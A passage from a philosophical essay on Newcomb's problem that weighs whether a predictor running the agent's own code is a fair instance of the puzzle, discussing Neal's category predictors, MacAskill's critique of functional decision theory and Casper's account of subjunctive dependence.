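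Wolpert and Benford complained that the two sides assume incompatible probability models. The listing partly settles this by making the prediction match the actual choice every time. It leaves open Drescher's question of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

In 1977 J. L. Mackie made the more serious charge that no conceivable situation satisfies "the whole of what it is natural to take as the intended specification". The listing is coherent, since anyone can run it, but it doesn't satisfy the whole natural specification. For example, its agent doesn't know that the predictor has finished. Neal also reports that Mackie considered it idle to ask what someone should do if their previous character already determines the choice. Mackie softened this for cases where the determination isn't rigid, but in the listing it is completely rigid.

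Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, disagrees with those who blame the puzzle on missing details. He thinks the problem is clear but paradoxical, so it has no right answer. In his view, the predictor mirrors the agent's own decision, and the agent is in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma against itself. He holds that the link between the choice and the contents of the box is deliberately inexplicable, so anyone who supplies a mechanism is adding to the story. He says that treating the problem as one of common causes, like the disease case, biases it toward two-boxing. The same complaint would apply to code that biases it toward one-boxing.

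Nozick's brain-measuring student counts against Slezak, because it shows that Nozick saw a mechanism as compatible with his story. Slezak has a better argument about timing. A predictor can examine only an earlier brain state, but what matters is the state at the moment of decision. Common-cause accounts leave a gap between the two, in which the person might depart from what the earlier state indicated. The program version has no such gap, because the same code produces both the prediction and the choice.

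Nozick deliberately left his description of the predictor's method incomplete. This wouldn't matter if every method led to the same advice, but Neal argues that the advice depends on the method.

### Prediction by category

Neal begins with a predictor that someone could build today. It sorts participants into categories by features such as birthplace, height or brain volume, and bases its predictions on how often people in each category take one box.

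In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a first group, where 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a second group, where 55% do. If the predictor always predicts each group's more common choice, it is correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these figures equal, Neal has it predict one-boxing for everyone in the second group and for a random 13.9% of the first. It is then correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, well above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box.

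The predictor also has to find out how often each group takes one box when the choice is real. Neal suggests deceiving a sample of people. The predictor tells them it has a certain accuracy, fakes the evidence, and watches what they do. If their choices don't allow it to reach that accuracy, it tries a lower figure on a new sample, and repeats this until the claim would be true.

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran an experiment along these lines, though with very small prizes. They told 40 people that a program had analyzed their answers to earlier questions. They also claimed that 92% of people who had taken one box had found the larger prize in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. No such program existed. Of the 40 people, 65% took one box and the rest took both. Afterward, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted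 the choices of about 70% of each group from their earlier answers. Neal thinks this is probably an overestimate, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

A category problem isn't valid if participants know both their category and how the predictor treats it, because they then know how likely the box is to be full and their own choice gives them no further evidence. Neal shows that the problem remains valid if they don't know their category, as is plausible when the category depends on brain volume or a gene variant. It can also remain valid if they know their category but have no idea how its members usually choose.

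### Why Neal takes both boxes here

Neal builds up to two-boxing through easier cases. The first is the smoking example from the tickle defence, with a lesion in place of the gene. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. To rule out the tickle defence, Neal changes the case so that everybody wants to smoke and knows the facts, and the lesion affects only which decision rule people follow. EDT then seems to recommend not smoking. Neal thinks smoking is still right, because not smoking does nothing to prevent cancer.

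Next he describes an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It fills all the boxes if most people in the population would take one box, and none if most would take both. Participants know that either 80% or 20% of the population would take one box, and think each equally likely. A person who considers themselves typical and takes one box should then expect to find the million with probability

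```
(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8
```

EDT therefore recommends one box. But either everyone in this population finds the million or no one does, and in both cases the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer therefore doesn't apply here.

A predictor that uses several categories does something similar for each group, though one-boxers can end up richer on average. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, food and reading. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because it has seen church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Participants don't know which records it uses or why those records are related to people's choices. Neal thinks anyone who knew all the causes would take both boxes, and that not knowing them is no reason to take only one.

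He finds a simpler version of this argument in the philosopher John Pollock's work. A predictor reads a gene that has a one-box variant and a two-box variant. Before choosing, a participant can pay $500 for a test that shows which variant they have. Pollock says that taking both boxes would be rational after either result, so the participant should take both without paying for the test.

Ahmed rejects the last step because the person's choice is evidence about the box only before the test. The situations before and after the test are therefore different problems and may have different answers. He says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT, the same charge that one-boxers face over the code. Neal replies with the case of the lesion that affects people's decision rules. Under EDT, a person should apparently pay to find out whether they have the lesion and then smoke whatever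 the result, which Neal considers clearly irrational.

Whoever is right about the gene, Pollock's argument fails in the program version because a test that revealed the prediction would also reveal the choice. The tickle defence fails for the same reason.

In the program version, the agent may also be the simulation, which is a reason to one-box that category and gene predictors don't provide. Neal therefore uses CDT to derive one-boxing when the predictor simulates the agent and two-boxing when it relies on categories. If he is right that near-perfect prediction of people requires simulation, a record of accurate predictions like the one Nozick describes is evidence that the participant may be in a simulation.

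### MacAskill's objection to FDT

FDT's advice can also vary with the method of prediction, which the philosopher William MacAskill considers a fault. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he points out that a predictor doesn't have to run anything like a person's decision procedure. It might know only where the person is from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or it might have painted the transparent box the person's favorite color, knowing that they will find that box hard to leave behind.

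On the most natural reading, FDT treats such links as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people rely on such links, so FDT recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems. Abram Demski, another participant in the debate, suggested to him that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, because the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

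He also argues that FDT's advice changes at arbitrary points. Suppose a physical process, S, makes people inclined to take one box and also puts the million in the opaque box. FDT treats this like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Then suppose instead that another agent examines S, sees that it will make the person take one box, and puts the million in. This agent is making a prediction, so a defender of FDT will presumably recommend taking one box, although the money still depends on S. FDT's advice therefore has to switch at some level of the agent's understanding of what it is doing, which could be full, partial or absent.

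MacAskill's second example removes the extra agent and gradually makes S more complicated, until it resembles a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would make FDT switch from taking two boxes to taking one.

Defenders of FDT have a good answer to the first example, which is that adding an agent who reads S does not change what FDT recommends. An agent that examines only S learns about a cause of the person's inclinations, not about what the person's decision procedure returns. FDT can therefore recommend taking both boxes whether S directly determines what is in the box or an agent reads S and fills it. If S instead reflects the output of the decision procedure, FDT recommends taking one box in both cases.

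The gradual sequence is harder to answer. Defenders of FDT can correctly reply that CDT has sudden changes too. A slight nudge to a coin might determine whether the million depends causally on the person's act, and once the person knows how the coin landed, CDT's advice depends on the result. But a causal influence can also weaken by degrees, and CDT's estimate of an act's value then changes by degrees. If a process either computes the agent's function or doesn't, FDT's estimate of how much more one-boxing is worth than two-boxing can jump from −$1,000 to $999,000 in a single step. To avoid this, defenders of FDT need an account of partial dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't supply.

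MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same function in different notation if it means the opposite abroad. He concludes that whether a predictor has run someone's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

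These objections are weaker against the program version than against FDT in general. Lines 2 and 7 call the same function, and lines 3 and 8 test its output for the same words. The listing is therefore an unusually favorable case for FDT, and success there is little evidence of how the theory would handle the predictor who knows only that someone is Scottish.

### Whether accurate prediction requires the agent's function

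Some defenders of FDT deny that the listing is unusual in this way. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that the predictor is so reliable because it has an accurate model of the agent. Predicting what a calculator will show for 34 + 42 seems to require knowing that the calculator adds, and anyone who knows this can work out 76. Similarly, a predictor that models the agent's decision procedure works out the same answer as the agent, whatever method it uses.

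This requires less than Neal's detailed simulation, because the predictor only has to reproduce the part of a person that determines this choice. It might be able to predict that someone will take one box but not what they would draw if handed a pencil.

The difference matters to the argument from simulation. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* considers a predictor that deduces a person's choice by carefully analyzing their brain. FDT's advice seems to stay the same, but the person no longer has any particular reason to think they might be a simulation, so CDT would go back to recommending both boxes. The two theories can therefore agree when a very accurate predictor runs the agent's code but disagree when it analyzes the code instead.

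Accurate prediction does not always require the agent's function. If a gene completely determined how people chose, a predictor could read it and always be right without working out anybody's reasoning. The claim that prediction requires the function is more plausible for actual people, whose choices depend on many arguments and memories, but that is a fact about people and not part of Nozick's description.

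Stephen Casper, who defends FDT, considered a predictor that relies on statistics alone. It predicts what an agent will do from the agent's observed behavior in other situations, perhaps including other Newcomb problems. Casper thought this case fell outside Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence, because the predictor doesn't compute the agent's function, but had the same effect. He proposed that a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that the prediction uses correlations that a different choice of source code for the agent couldn't disrupt.

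A critic answered that the original definition already covers such predictors. He imagined one that has watched an agent play 100 earlier games and predicts one-boxing if the agent took one box in more than half of them. The predictor never computes the agent's function, but the agent computed it in all of those games. If the function returns "one box", the record shows one-boxing and the agent gets $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 if it returns "two boxes".

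He added that an agent could exploit this predictor by taking one box slightly more than half the time. The predictor would always fill the box, and the agent would average almost $1,000,500 a game. The predictor would then be right only about half the time, so it would no longer be the reliable predictor that Nozick described.

Casper accepted the critic's reading of the definition and said he had been criticizing something closer to MacAskill's version. But he still thought his own definition was more useful for an agent that can change its strategy between games, since its record then doesn't reveal what it will do next. The critic replied that if the agent's code has changed, neither definition counts the prediction as fully dependent on it.

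The critic's reply works because the predictor watched the same agent. MacAskill's predictor knows only how other Scots have chosen. If a Scottish person had run different code from the start, the prediction would have been the same, so it doesn't depend on the person under Casper's definition. Under the original definition, it would depend on the person only if those other people decided by the same procedure. A purely statistical predictor can therefore fit Nozick's description without giving FDT a reason to take one box.

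### A fair instance or a special case

The best argument that the program version is a fair instance of Nozick's problem is that the two-boxers' own claim is general, so it has to hold in this version too. They say that the box is already full or empty, so taking both boxes is better however the predictor works and however accurate it is. Lewis applied this reasoning to a perfect replica, and Joyce's conditions include an earlier state that always accompanies the act. Nozick didn't specify the predictor's method, so two-boxers can't exclude a method merely because it makes their argument look bad.

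Some defenders of FDT add that a fallible predictor raises no new issue. They think an agent can divide the problem into the case where the prediction is accurate and the case where it isn't, and that any real disagreement must be about the first. A causal decision theorist shouldn't accept this division. With the prediction held fixed, the act determines whether the prediction is accurate, so the agent can't hold accuracy constant while comparing acts.

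If the program is a fair instance of Nozick's problem, causal decision theorists have to say what the agent should do in it. Some will treat the first run as fixed and recommend taking both boxes, which defenders of FDT can cite as a counterexample to CDT. Others will recommend taking one box because the agent may be on line 2. They can keep CDT, but they have to give up the claim that two-boxing is right for every predictor.

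The opposing argument is that a predictor that runs the agent's code is a special case with its own answer. The agent can't tell whether the predictor has acted yet, and it couldn't learn the prediction and still have a choice. Neither is true with category and gene predictors, which fit Nozick's description at least as well. Neal's version of CDT recommends taking one box when the predictor runs the agent's code and two when it uses categories, and so does FDT on MacAskill's reading. Since these rival theories both treat the two cases differently, it is risky to infer the answer to one case from the answer to the other.

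If this is right, the program version can show at most that CDT gives bad advice to agents whose code others can run and who can rule out being the simulation. It can't show that CDT gives bad advice about Nozick's problem in general.

The argument for a special case is stronger, because the details the code adds change the advice, except under EDT. A defender of EDT can treat the code and a sufficiently accurate category predictor as the same problem, provided participants don't know so much that their choice stops being evidence. But they could already argue for one-boxing in the original problem, without the code.
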